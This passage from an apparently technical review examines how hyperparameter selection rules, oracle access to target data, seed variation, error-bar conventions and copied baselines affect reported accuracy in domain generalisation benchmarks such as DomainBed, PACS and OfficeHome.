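Another way to improve the selection score is to alter the validation images. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) trains on one domain only and selects on augmented versions of its images. When tuning the learning rate of a ResNet-18 on PACS, target accuracy was 58.0% with selection on ordinary images, 59.7% with selection on augmented images and 61.3% with the oracle. Ordinary validation did much worse when tuning the weight of a loss that emphasises shape, which is meant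 to help with new domains. The corresponding figures were 35.8%, 57.1% and 59.4%.

With a different network, a small vision transformer, augmented validation gained only 1.1 points for the learning rate and 0.1 for the loss weight. When the study compared methods on that network, ordinary validation produced a seven-way tie, so more trials scored the same way would not have helped. Augmented validation also assumes that the alterations resemble the real shift, a substantial assumption when the target domain is supposed to be unseen.

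### Checkpoints and weight averaging

Researchers often have to choose a checkpoint within each run as well as choose among trials. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, found that target accuracy can fluctuate a lot during training while source accuracy barely changes. The checkpoint with the best validation score may therefore have low target accuracy.

They dealt with this by averaging the weights. After an early starting step $t_0$, they kept a running mean of all the networks so far:

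$$\hat\theta_t = \frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{k=t_0}^{t}\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the full set of weights at step $k$. Training continues as usual, but the averaged network is the one they validate and test. The table shows the rank correlation between source and target accuracy across the checkpoints of a run on TerraIncognita.

| Camera location used as target | Ordinary weights | Averaged weights |
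|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Averaging also helped in most of the other cases tested, but not all. With photo as the PACS target, the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.38 with averaging. Accuracy on photo is so high that there may be little difference to rank.

A higher rank correlation between source and target accuracy doesn't always mean that selection matters more. If averaged weights improve smoothly during training, both accuracies rise together and the correlation is high, but the last checkpoint would do almost as well as the selected one. The practical benefit of averaging may come mostly from removing temporary drops in accuracy.

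Weight averaging did not solve the problem of choosing between trials. Arpit and colleagues found that source accuracy was a poor guide to target accuracy among independently trained networks, with or without averaging. In the two-score model, averaging could reduce $s$ by removing some random variation, but it does not ensure a high $r$ across trials.

"Ensemble of Averages" (Arpit et al., 2022) avoids selecting a single model. For each target domain, it trains six networks with different hyperparameters and seeds, averages each network's weights over the course of training, and combines the six networks' predictions. With a ResNet-50, this reached an average accuracy of 68.0% over five datasets, about four points above ordinary ERM. Because the prediction uses every trial, it doesn't depend on picking a good one. Classifying an image takes six times as much computation, however, so a fair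 comparison would also use an ensemble for the other method.

### The oracle as a budget of looks

The advantage that oracle selection brings depends on how many times the researcher looks at the target images. In the two-score model, a perfect oracle beats training-domain validation by

$$s\,m(n)\,(1-r)$$

The advantage of oracle selection over selection by source accuracy grows with the number of trials and the spread of their target accuracies, and it shrinks as source accuracy becomes a better predictor of target accuracy. An oracle score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many times target accuracy was checked during selection.

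DomainBed allows one look at the target per trial, so a 20-trial search gets 20 looks. A researcher who checked the target every 300 steps of a 5,000-step run would get about 17 looks per run, or 340 per search. If all 340 results were independent, $m(n)$ would rise from 1.87 to 2.92, and with $s = 2$ the expected score would rise by about two points. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller, but the fluctuations that Arpit and colleagues observed suggest it wouldn't be negligible.

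Limiting the number of evaluations on the target domain also makes oracle selection imperfect. With photo as the PACS target and 20 trials, ERM scored 96.2% with oracle selection and 97.2% with training-domain validation. Oracle selection used only 334 photos and could not include earlier checkpoints. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of target images instead of the number of evaluations, but the results varied too much. They recommend that researchers clearly label oracle results and state how they limited access to the target domain.

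Yu and colleagues treat oracle selection as a leak of test information. They propose testing each model on several domains to reduce the leak, and they measured how much this helps on DomainNet and NICO++. NICO++ contains 88,866 photos in six domains with different settings, such as grass, water or dim light. They split the six domains of each dataset into two groups of three, trained on one group, and tested on the other. The oracle picked the hyperparameters with the best accuracy on one, two or all three test domains. The table shows the oracle's advantage over training-domain validation, in points.

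| Target domains | Tuned on one | Tuned on two | Tuned on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The advantage could only shrink or stay the same, because one setting for three domains can't do better on average than the best setting for each. In the first row, the experiment shows that it shrank by 42% to 0.72 points, which is still enough to matter when comparing methods with similar scores.

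The two-score model gives similar reductions. Suppose that $K$ targets all have the same $s$ and the same correlation $r$ with the selection score, and that their accuracies have correlation $\rho$ with one another across trials. The oracle's expected advantage is then

$$s\,m(n)\left(\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}} - r\right)$$

With $r$ and $\rho$ both at 0.5, the part in brackets is 0.50 for one target, 0.37 for two and 0.32 for three, a total reduction of 37%. The reduction is larger when the targets have less in common.

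This remedy needs datasets with many domains. Testing on two PACS domains at once would leave only two for training, making the task harder and different from the usual one, so Yu and colleagues kept a single target for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome in their rerun.

### If every method uses the test data

Even if oracle scores are too high, they may still allow a fair comparison when every method gets the same treatment. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested this in ordinary supervised learning in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained eight network designs on each of five image and text datasets, for a total of 36,000 models. For each design on each dataset, they ran 30 searches of 30 trials, with a new data split for each search, and picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy.

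Selecting models on test data raised the reported test accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image dataset CIFAR-10, and by as much as 2.8 points for one model on a small text dataset. When one model at a time was tuned on test data and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. When all of them were tuned on test data, only two did, and each had almost the same score as the model it overtook.

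Fregonara and colleagues also found that the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 models. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because averaging over repeats reduces random variation but not the inflation, which goes in the same direction every time. With many repeats, even a small inflation can exceed the standard error.

The study is good evidence that mixing selection rules is worse than using a flawed one consistently. It is much weaker evidence about oracle selection in domain generalisation, because its validation and test images came from the same distribution. Apart from sampling error, the same settings do best on both sets, so any gain from tuning on the test set comes mostly from which images happen to be in it. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the chosen CIFAR-10 models on a separate set of similar images, that gain disappeared.

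Oracle selection in DomainBed uses 786 sketches to choose a network and 3,143 others to score it, so its advantage on sketches is a real improvement on images that played no part in the choice. Choosing with target images favours settings that suit sketches, which helps some methods more than others, as the published DomainBed scores for PACS show.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Oracle | Difference |
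|---|---|---|---|
| SagNet | 86.3 | 86.4 | 0.1 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 87.1 | 0.9 |
| ERM | 85.5 | 86.7 | 1.2 |
| MMD | 84.6 | 87.2 | 2.6 |
| Group DRO | 84.4 | 87.1 | 2.7 |

SagNet ranks first of the fourteen algorithms under training-domain validation and ninth with the oracle. MMD moves from a tie for eighth to a tie for first. Over all fourteen, the rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.3, whereas Fregonara and colleagues found at least 0.976 on every dataset. Many of the DomainBed differences are within their error bars, and three repeats give a noisier ranking than 30, so chance explains part of the gap between these correlations. Even so, using the oracle for every algorithm does not make the comparison fair here. In the two-score model, the oracle's advantage is larger for methods that are sensitive to their settings (large $s$) or hard to tune from source images (small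 $r$).

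## Repeating the search and reading the error bars

A score such as 86.2 ± 0.3, described as a "mean over three seeds", can come from three different procedures. The researcher may have run the whole search three times, run it once and retrained the best configuration, or trained three networks at settings fixed in advance. The error bar reflects different sources of random variation in each case.

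### What the three runs have in common

| Procedure | Redrawn for each result | Shared by all three results | What a comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three complete searches | hyperparameters, initial weights, image order, data split | search space, budget, selection rule | which method does better when tuned this way |
| One search, winner retrained | initial weights, image order, sometimes the split | the winning hyperparameters | which of two winning configurations is better |
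| Three runs at fixed settings | initial weights, image order, sometimes the split | settings chosen beforehand | which method is better at those settings |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran complete searches, whereas Rai and Kurmi (2026) fixed the settings in *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition*. The paper adds a penalty that keeps a network's features stable when its attention pattern changes, and tests it on PACS and VLCS with three seeds and a penalty weight of 1.0 throughout. Its error bars therefore can't show whether the penalty would help someone who tuned its weight, or how much tuning the baseline would narrow the gap.

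The largest studies of these kinds of luck come from ordinary supervised learning. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied two image tasks, two language tasks and one immunology task. They changed one source of randomness at a time, with 200 training runs for each. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and changing the order of the examples had about the same effect as changing the weights.

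They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of several tuning methods. On average, the winners' results varied about as much as those of networks that differed only in their initial weights. Each search had up to 200 trials, and the validation data resembled the test data. A 20-trial search on PACS probably leaves more variation, because source-domain accuracy is a weaker guide to target-domain accuracy.

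### Why retraining the winner is not enough

Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a mean of $k$ scores that share some of their luck:

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

Here $V$ is the variance of one score and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the scores. With complete repeats, $\rho$ is zero and the variance of the mean shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. Retrained winners share their hyperparameters, so $\rho$ is positive and the variance of the mean never falls below $\rho V$.

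If luck in the search and luck in training each have a standard deviation of one point, then $V = 2$, and $\rho = 0.5$ for retrained winners.

| Procedure | True standard error of the mean | Standard error the scores would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Three complete searches | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| One search, winner run with 3 seeds | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| One search, winner run with 100 seeds | 1.00 | 0.10 |

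If a researcher compares two equally good methods this way, with one search and three seeds per method, a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time will give one about 24% of the time. With ten seeds per method, the rate rises to just over half, because extra seeds shrink the error bars but don't reduce the variation between searches.

Complete repeats take a lot of computing time. In one set of experiments, Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for 100 complete repeats, compared with 21 hours for one search followed by 100 retrainings. When they changed only the initial weights, 100 retrainings gave an estimate no more precise than two complete repeats, even on the most favourable task. Changing everything except the hyperparameters, including the data split, matched the precision of anywhere from two to 100 complete repeats, depending on the task. A researcher who has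 time for only one search should therefore at least redraw the split for each run.

New splits reuse the same images. DomainBed scores a PACS network on 3,143 of the 3,929 sketches. If accuracy on those images is near 80%, it estimates accuracy on sketches in general with a standard error of about 0.7 points. Two repeats share most of their scored sketches, so the spread between repeats reflects only part of this uncertainty. The missing part matters less when comparing two methods on the same images, because an unusually hard set of sketches lowers both scores.

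The relative sizes of these sources of variation also depend on the task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a language model and tested it on 1,000 items, found that variation between training seeds was about twice the sampling error of the test. On PACS, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) trained a ResNet-50 with three seeds at fixed settings. The model's accuracy was 96.46 ± 0.19 on validation data from familiar domains and 82.83 ± 1.32 on unseen domains.

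According to the study, such variation is too small to change its conclusions. That is reasonable for its own comparison, where the best of the four networks in its seed test beat the ResNet-50 by almost ten points, but it would not be for a claimed gain of one point over ERM.

### Standard deviation or standard error

The number after "±" may be a standard deviation, which describes how much single results vary, or a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of their mean. For $k$ independent results,

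$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The DomainBed tables give standard errors, while Rai and Kurmi give standard deviations. With three results, the standard deviation is 1.73 times the standard error, so ERM's 85.5 ± 0.2 on PACS would be 85.5 ± 0.35 in Rai and Kurmi's format.

Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), authors should make clear whether they report the standard deviation or the standard error, and which sources of variation it captures. Readers need both answers because a standard error computed by retraining the winning configuration three times leaves out variation from the hyperparameter search.

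Three results also give only a very rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. Very small error bars in a results table are often due to chance, so SagNet's ± 0.1 on OfficeHome, compared with ERM's ± 0.3, does not show that SagNet is three times as stable.

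### Testing CORAL against ERM

A t-test divides the difference between two means by the standard error of that difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}}$$

With three repeats per method, a difference is significant at the 5% level if $t$ exceeds about 2.78. With many repeats, the threshold would be 1.96. It is higher here because three repeats give a poor estimate of the spread. The next table shows the results of this test for the DomainBed scores under training-domain validation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good.

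| Dataset | CORAL | ERM | Difference | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.007 |
| PACS | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| VLCS | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.15 |

Only the OfficeHome difference passes the 5% threshold. But CORAL is one of 13 algorithms compared with ERM, and of these three datasets, OfficeHome is where it did best against ERM. With enough comparisons, some p-values will be low by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

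| Comparisons | Required p | Required t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 13 rivals on one dataset | 0.0038 | 6.0 |
| 13 rivals on three datasets | 0.0013 | 8.1 |
| 13 rivals on all seven datasets | 0.0005 | 10.1 |

CORAL's 5.2 on OfficeHome fails even the mildest correction. (The published figures are rounded, so the exact value could lie anywhere from 4.2 to 6.5, but no value in that range passes the correction for three datasets.)

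Failing the test doesn't show that CORAL and ERM are equally good. The corrected thresholds are high mainly because each spread comes from three numbers. The separate results for OfficeHome's four domains contain more information, and CORAL was ahead in all of them, by 4.0 points on art, 2.0 on clipart, 0.7 on product and 1.8 on real-world images. Combining the eight domain errors gives a $t$ of about 7.6 with a p-value below 0.0001, which would pass the correction for all seven datasets. That calculation treats the domains as independent, which is doubtful because the searches within a repeat apparently share a data split, but CORAL's lead on OfficeHome is probably still real.

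Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no improvement over ERM was significant in a t-test at the 5% level, but this can't refer to single datasets. On OfficeHome, the improvements from CORAL, SagNet and Mixup are all significant without a correction. On Colored MNIST, the ARM method scored 56.2 ± 0.2 against ERM's 51.5 ± 0.1, a $t$ of about 21, which is significant under every correction in the table.

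ARM's result also shows that a statistically significant gain need not mean better domain generalisation. Nearly all of its gain came from the two domains where colour predicts the label in the usual direction. In the third domain, where that relationship is reversed, it scored 10.2%, about the same as ERM. It reached 82.0% in one of the first two domains and must have relied on colour to do so, because the shape of the digit alone allows only 75%.

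The statement presumably refers to the average over seven datasets, for which the paper prints no standard errors. Combining the errors of the individual datasets gives a standard error of 0.32 points for the difference between CORAL and ERM. CORAL's lead of 0.9 points then has a $t$ of 2.8, which is almost exactly at the threshold for a single comparison and well below the 6.0 needed for 13 comparisons. "Not significant" is the right conclusion after correcting for multiple comparisons, but without the correction the result is too close to the threshold to judge from rounded figures.

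### Getting more from a few repeats

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend running both methods on the same data split and seeds in each repeat, then testing the paired differences. Pairing removes luck that affects both methods equally. With only three repeats, however, the test estimates one spread from three differences, which raises the threshold for $t$ from 2.78 to 4.30. If the two methods' scores vary equally, pairing then helps only when their correlation is above about 0.58.

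The resulting intervals can be very wide. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image-recognition system over three paired seeds. The mean difference was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. That result is consistent with either a loss or a gain of half a point.

Tests based only on the order of the scores don't assume a normal distribution, but with three repeats per method they can't reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Three scores from each of two methods can be ordered by method in 20 ways, so even if every CORAL score beat every ERM score, the two-sided p-value would be 2/20, or 0.1.

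A significant difference may also be too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the probability that method A beats method B in a single comparison, and calling a result meaningful only if that probability is clearly above 50% and could plausibly exceed 75%. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a 75% probability corresponds to a true difference of about 0.95 standard deviations.

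On PACS, the published figures would imply a probability of about 87% that a run of CORAL beats a run of ERM, but those figures come from three repeats of each method, and the recommended minimum is 29. In simulations with 50 runs, the criterion gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75%.

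### One failed search in a mean

A single failed repeat can dominate an average of three. On OfficeHome's product images, MMD scored 50.2 ± 19.9 under leave-one-domain-out validation but 74.3 ± 0.1 under training-domain validation, with the same sampled settings to choose from.

The individual scores are not in the paper, but the mean and standard error nearly determine them. If two repeats score $a$ and one scores $b$, with a gap of $D = a - b$, the mean is $a - D/3$ and the standard error is $D/3$. A mean of 50.2 and a standard error of 19.9 then give

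$$a = 50.2 + 19.9 = 70.1, \qquad b = 50.2 - 2 \times 19.9 = 10.4$$

Two repeats therefore probably scored near 70 and one near 10. This is an inference, since the two better repeats may not have scored the same. But no method averaged more than 77 on product images, and if no single repeat of MMD scored above 77 either, the worst one must have scored between 10 and 12.

That repeat lowered MMD's product score by about 20 points, its OfficeHome average by 5 and its average over all seven datasets by 0.7. Without it, MMD would have scored about 65.2 on OfficeHome, close to ERM's 65.7, instead of the published 60.2.

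A t-test is poor at detecting such a failure. One bad result among three moves the mean by $D/3$, which is exactly the standard error, so $t$ stays near 1 however large the failure is. On product images, MMD scores 24.4 points below ERM, with a $t$ of only 1.2. The difference is not significant, but one of the three searches apparently produced a useless network, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use MMD.

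The same arithmetic doesn't always give a clear answer. For MMD on DomainNet, 23.4 ± 9.5 fits two repeats near 33 and one near 4, but it also fits one near 42 and two near 14. ERM scored 40.9 on DomainNet, so a repeat near 42 is possible, and MMD may have failed in either one repeat or two.

Changing only the seed can produce a similar split. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks to judge whether two shapes are the same, using five seeds that affected only how the images were grouped into batches. For one of its two best configurations, three seeds did well on all three unfamiliar test sets and two did much worse. For the other, one of the five seeds failed. The study reports medians, which describe a typical run better than means do but don't show the failures at all, so the individual scores are more useful than either.

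### Seed noise in a recent benchmark

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, applied much of DomainBed's approach to models that combine inputs such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers nine methods and six datasets, and they trained 7,402 networks for it. For each method and dataset, they tried the default hyperparameters and 10 random settings, chose the best by training-domain validation, and retrained it with two more seeds.

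One of the datasets, HAC, shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same seven actions. With video and sound, MOOSA scored highest at 70.95 ± 1.26, and ERM scored 68.93 ± 1.59. The ± values are standard deviations, so the standard errors are 0.73 and 0.92, and the difference of 2.02 points has a $t$ of 1.7. Mistaking the standard deviations for standard errors would give a $t$ of 1.0. MOOSA and the next two methods were within 0.8 points of one another. Dong and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the top methods is unreliable and that the gain over ERM is comparable to the variation between seeds.

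The order of the leaders is unreliable, but the printed standard deviations probably overstate the noise in the comparison with ERM. ERM's standard deviations on the three target domains were 1.78, 1.71 and 1.29, and the printed 1.59 is their average. MOOSA's printed figure is also an average of this kind, to within rounding. The standard deviation of the average score is that large only if the scores on all three domains rise and fall together from seed to seed. If they vary independently, it would be 0.93 for ERM and 0.76 for MOOSA, and $t$ would be about 2.9. That difference would be statistically significant in a single test, but not after correcting for comparisons with eight rivals.

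MOOSA also ranked first or second under every seed, while ERM ranked between fifth and seventh. But each method had only one search on the dataset, so any luck in that search affects the results for all three seeds. The results are reasonable evidence that MOOSA's chosen configuration beats ERM's, but weaker evidence that MOOSA would beat ERM again after new searches.

Dong and colleagues also argue that limited tuning can't explain the marginal gains they found, because it affects every method, including ERM. But small equal budgets tend to favour ERM, so limited tuning could have produced that finding. The gains also weren't marginal on every dataset. The best method beat ERM by 5.1 points on a dataset of kitchen videos and by 8.3 points on one of motor faults.

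### Why the best of many methods looks better than it is

Suppose 13 methods are all exactly as good as ERM, and each published score has a standard error of 0.65 points, which is typical of ERM's rivals on PACS in the DomainBed table. The highest of the 13 scores will be about 1.1 points above the true value on average, and the method that gets it will usually have had good luck. Bouthillier and colleagues note that the choice of winner is inevitably somewhat arbitrary in competitions with hundreds of entrants.

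We can estimate how much of a lead is luck. The variance of the 13 published scores is roughly the variance in the methods' true quality plus the variance due to noise, which the standard errors give us. On PACS, the scores have a variance of 1.04 and noise accounts for 0.43, which leaves 59% for real differences. The best guess for a rival's true score is therefore 59% of the way from the average of all 13 to its published score. The table adjusts CORAL's score this way and leaves ERM's as published.

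| Dataset | Share of variance due to real differences | CORAL's published lead | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 59% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| VLCS | 41% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| OfficeHome | 56% | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The adjustment is rough and may subtract too much, because it assumes that all the methods are equally noisy, while CORAL's error bars on PACS and OfficeHome were smaller than most. But the adjusted lead on OfficeHome is close to the 1.1 points in the preprint of the DomainBed study.

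MOOSA lost its lead on HAC when Dong and colleagues replaced the video and sound encoders with transformers. It scored 73.8, ERM scored 74.7, and a different method came first. The new encoders could suit MOOSA less well, or its first result could have been partly luck, and we can't tell which from these scores.

Researchers can also create this effect within one method by reporting only its best seeds. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, warned that some papers on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error) reported only the best few of their runs. Averaging the best three of ten runs overstates a method's mean score by about 1.07 standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 1.32 points found for the ResNet-50 on PACS, the reported score would rise by 1.4 points without any change to the method.

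Henderson and colleagues also trained one configuration with ten seeds and divided the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed with a reported p-value of 0.0016, although only the seeds differed. Their test covered the whole course of training, where neighbouring points are closely related, so the p-value is probably too small.

A seed that scores higher on the test set may not give a better network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) cites earlier work that found seeds whose CIFAR-10 scores differed by 1.3 points. Its own experiments suggest that in standard training, such gaps come mostly from independent errors on those test images and would largely disappear on new ones.

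## Judging a reported gain against published baselines

Suppose a paper reports 69.0% on OfficeHome for a new method and 66.5% for ERM. A t-test on those scores accounts only for the variation that their error bars capture. If the ERM score comes from another group's experiment, the two results may also differ in code, hyperparameter search and training schedule, which the error bars don't cover. It makes sense to check where the baseline came from and how far other papers' ERM scores are from it before checking the search budget, search ranges, selection rule and network. These first two checks take a few minutes and are often enough to put a one-point gain in doubt.

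### Was the baseline rerun or copied?

A baseline whose error bars match those in an earlier paper has usually been copied. Wang, Grigsby and Qi (2023) propose *PGrad*, which trains briefly on each source domain in turn, finds the main directions in which the weights moved, and updates the network along them. Their results table lists ERM at 85.5 ± 0.2 on PACS, 77.5 ± 0.4 on VLCS and 66.5 ± 0.3 on OfficeHome, exactly as in the 2021 DomainBed results. It also repeats MMD's 23.4 ± 9.5 on DomainNet, so the baselines include the result of a 2021 search that went badly wrong.

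Copying baseline results from published papers saves a lot of computing, and it does little harm if the new method uses the same code and hyperparameter search as the old ones. Otherwise, the reported gain includes the effect of every difference between the two set-ups.

A gain over a published baseline can disappear when the method is rerun, as RSC's did on PACS. During training, RSC suppresses the features the network relies on most, so that the network has to learn others as well. Its originally published average was 87.8, which is 2.3 points above ERM's in DomainBed. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC, it scored 85.2, which is 0.3 points below ERM.

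Two other groups have since reported scores for both methods. Thomas, Mahajan and colleagues reported theirs in *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* (2021), while testing AdaClust, a method that sorts the training images into clusters and gives the classifier each cluster's average features as an extra input. Yu and colleagues got their scores using networks pretrained without labels.

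| Source of the scores | RSC | ERM | RSC's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC as first published, ERM from DomainBed | 87.8 | 85.5 | 2.3 |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, training-domain validation | 85.2 | 85.5 | −0.3 |
| Same, leave-one-domain-out validation | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 |
| Same, oracle | 86.2 | 86.7 | −0.5 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 87.7 | 83.2 | 4.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 1.8 |
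| Same, vision transformer | 86.8 | 85.8 | 1.0 |

The original 87.8 didn't necessarily come from tuning on the test images. The oracle reached only 86.2 in DomainBed, so a 20-trial search that checks the target once per trial doesn't reproduce the published score. Checking the target throughout training might reproduce it, and so might a better implementation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge as a possibility for the methods they reran.

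The 87.7 from Thomas and colleagues is harder to explain. It is within 0.1 of the original score but 5.1 points above the DomainBed score under nominally the same selection rule. In the same table, RSC is 3.1 points below ERM on OfficeHome. RSC's lead on PACS ranges from −0.5 to 4.5 points depending on who reports it. The reruns by Yu and colleagues suggest that the method may have some value, although their ResNet-50 score for it has an error of ± 1.9.

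### How much ERM's own score varies

A gain over a copied baseline score should at least exceed the differences between published scores for that baseline. The next table lists ERM's scores from six sets of experiments, all with a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

| Source of the ERM score | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed preprint, 2020 (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 |
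| DomainBed at ICLR, 2021 (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 |
| *SWAD*, 2021 | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 |
| AdaClust's ablation, 2021 (Thomas and colleagues) | 84.0 | 77.4 | 64.8 |
| Ramé and colleagues, 2022 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 67.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | 85.3 | 77.1 | 65.5 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | **1.7** | **0.5** | **2.8** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.7** | **0.2** | **1.2** |

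On OfficeHome, the highest and lowest ERM scores differ by more than CORAL's 2.2-point lead in DomainBed. Their standard deviation is 1.2, about four times the standard error of 0.3 that the ICLR paper reports for ERM.

If a group copies ERM's score and runs only its own method, these differences between groups affect both scores and don't cancel out. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.2 × √2 = 1.7 points, so a method that does nothing would still show the 2.5-point lead from the opening example, or a larger one, about 7% of the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from six results that are not a random sample.

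ERM's results vary much less on VLCS, partly by luck. Its published standard errors on VLCS are mostly 0.3 or more, so the six results should differ by more than they do. The error bars are therefore a better guide to the uncertainty on VLCS than the spread between results.

An average can also hide large differences on individual domains. The average PACS scores from the two DomainBed versions and Yu and colleagues are within 0.4 points of each other, but their scores are 88.1, 84.7 and 86.1 with art as the target, and 78.0, 80.8 and 80.4 with cartoon. A three-point gain that a paper highlights on art may therefore reflect only this variation between baselines.

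The two DomainBed versions both used 20 trials and three repeats, so the one-point drop on OfficeHome must come from the code or from chance. With standard errors of 0.5 and 0.3, chance alone is a reasonable explanation.

The difference between the preprint and Yu and colleagues looks more systematic. Their ERM scores are lower in every OfficeHome domain, by 1.6 points on art and real-world images, 2.3 on clipart and 2.6 on product. They decayed the learning rate on a cosine schedule and apparently ran 10 trials instead of 20. The smaller budget probably isn't the main cause. Drawing 10 normally distributed scores instead of 20 lowers the expected best by 0.33 standard deviations, so it would explain a two-point gap only if the scores had a standard deviation of six points.

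*SWAD* and Ramé and colleagues have two of the three highest OfficeHome scores, and neither tried a learning rate above 0.00005. This low cap might help, since the evidence on pretraining below suggests that too much fine-tuning does harm on this dataset. But the preprint scored 67.5 with much higher rates in its range, so the cap can't be the whole explanation.

The lowest score is the hardest to explain, because AdaClust's main results table reports 67.2 for ERM on OfficeHome, 2.4 points above the ablation. The table's heading is "leave-one-domain-out validation", but the paper's text uses that term for rotating the target domain. The table's ERM scores (83.2 on PACS, 76.7 on VLCS and 67.2 on OfficeHome) are each within 0.1 of those the DomainBed preprint reports under true leave-one-domain-out validation, which suggests that the heading is correct for ERM.

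The comparison with ERM depends on whether the heading is also right for AdaClust. In the preprint, ERM scored 2.4 points higher on PACS under training-domain validation than under leave-one-domain-out validation. If AdaClust was selected by training-domain validation and ERM by leave-one-domain-out validation, much of AdaClust's 3.8-point lead on PACS would come from the selection rule. In the ablation, where both were presumably selected by the same rule, the lead was 2.2 points.

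### What recent search budgets leave in doubt

A group that runs its own baseline may still tune it less thoroughly than its new method. The table compares the hyperparameter searches in four papers from 2023 to 2026.

| Paper | Settings tried per target domain | Runs per method on PACS | Baseline scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 2, in each of 3 searches | 24 | apparently from the 2021 DomainBed table |
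| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | 10, then the winner with 2 more seeds | 48 | own runs |
| *Moment Alignment*, 2025 | 5, with 3 runs each | 60 | own runs |
| *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, 2026 | 20, in each of 3 searches | 240 | from the 2021 DomainBed table |

A budget of only two settings by itself works against the new method, because the best of two trials tends to score well below the best of 20. If PGrad had drawn its two trials from DomainBed's full ranges, its lead over ERM would be even more impressive.

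Wang and colleagues deliberately searched a narrower space than those ranges so that two draws would not miss the good settings. They fixed the batch size and both of the method's learning rates, and varied only dropout and weight decay. The doubt is therefore about how they found the fixed values. They report that an outer learning rate of 0.1 "works consistently well on each dataset", which implies that they looked at results on each dataset, though not necessarily on target images.

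A further setting, $k$, controls how many directions the update keeps. It is not part of the random search, but the paper compares values of $k$ on PACS by their target accuracy. For the PGrad-B variant, the four values tried gave 86.1, 86.4, 87.0 and 86.5, and the main table reports the 87.0. PGrad-B's lead over ERM on PACS is thus 1.5 points with the best $k$ and 0.6 with the worst.

This doesn't show that the group picked $k$ by its test score, since the main table reports 85.1 for plain PGrad although another value of $k$ reached 85.3. But the nominal budget of two leaves out at least the four values of $k$, and ERM had no equivalent. Counting only the trials in the official search can badly understate how many settings a group tried.

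On OfficeHome, PGrad-B scored 69.6, which is 3.1 points above the copied baseline and 2.0 above the highest ERM score in the table of baselines, so a weak baseline is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Part of the gain may come from step size, however. With three source domains, plain PGrad takes three small training steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, then moves the network by a tenth of the distance those steps covered. Each update therefore moves the weights at most about 0.3 times as far as one ordinary step at that rate.

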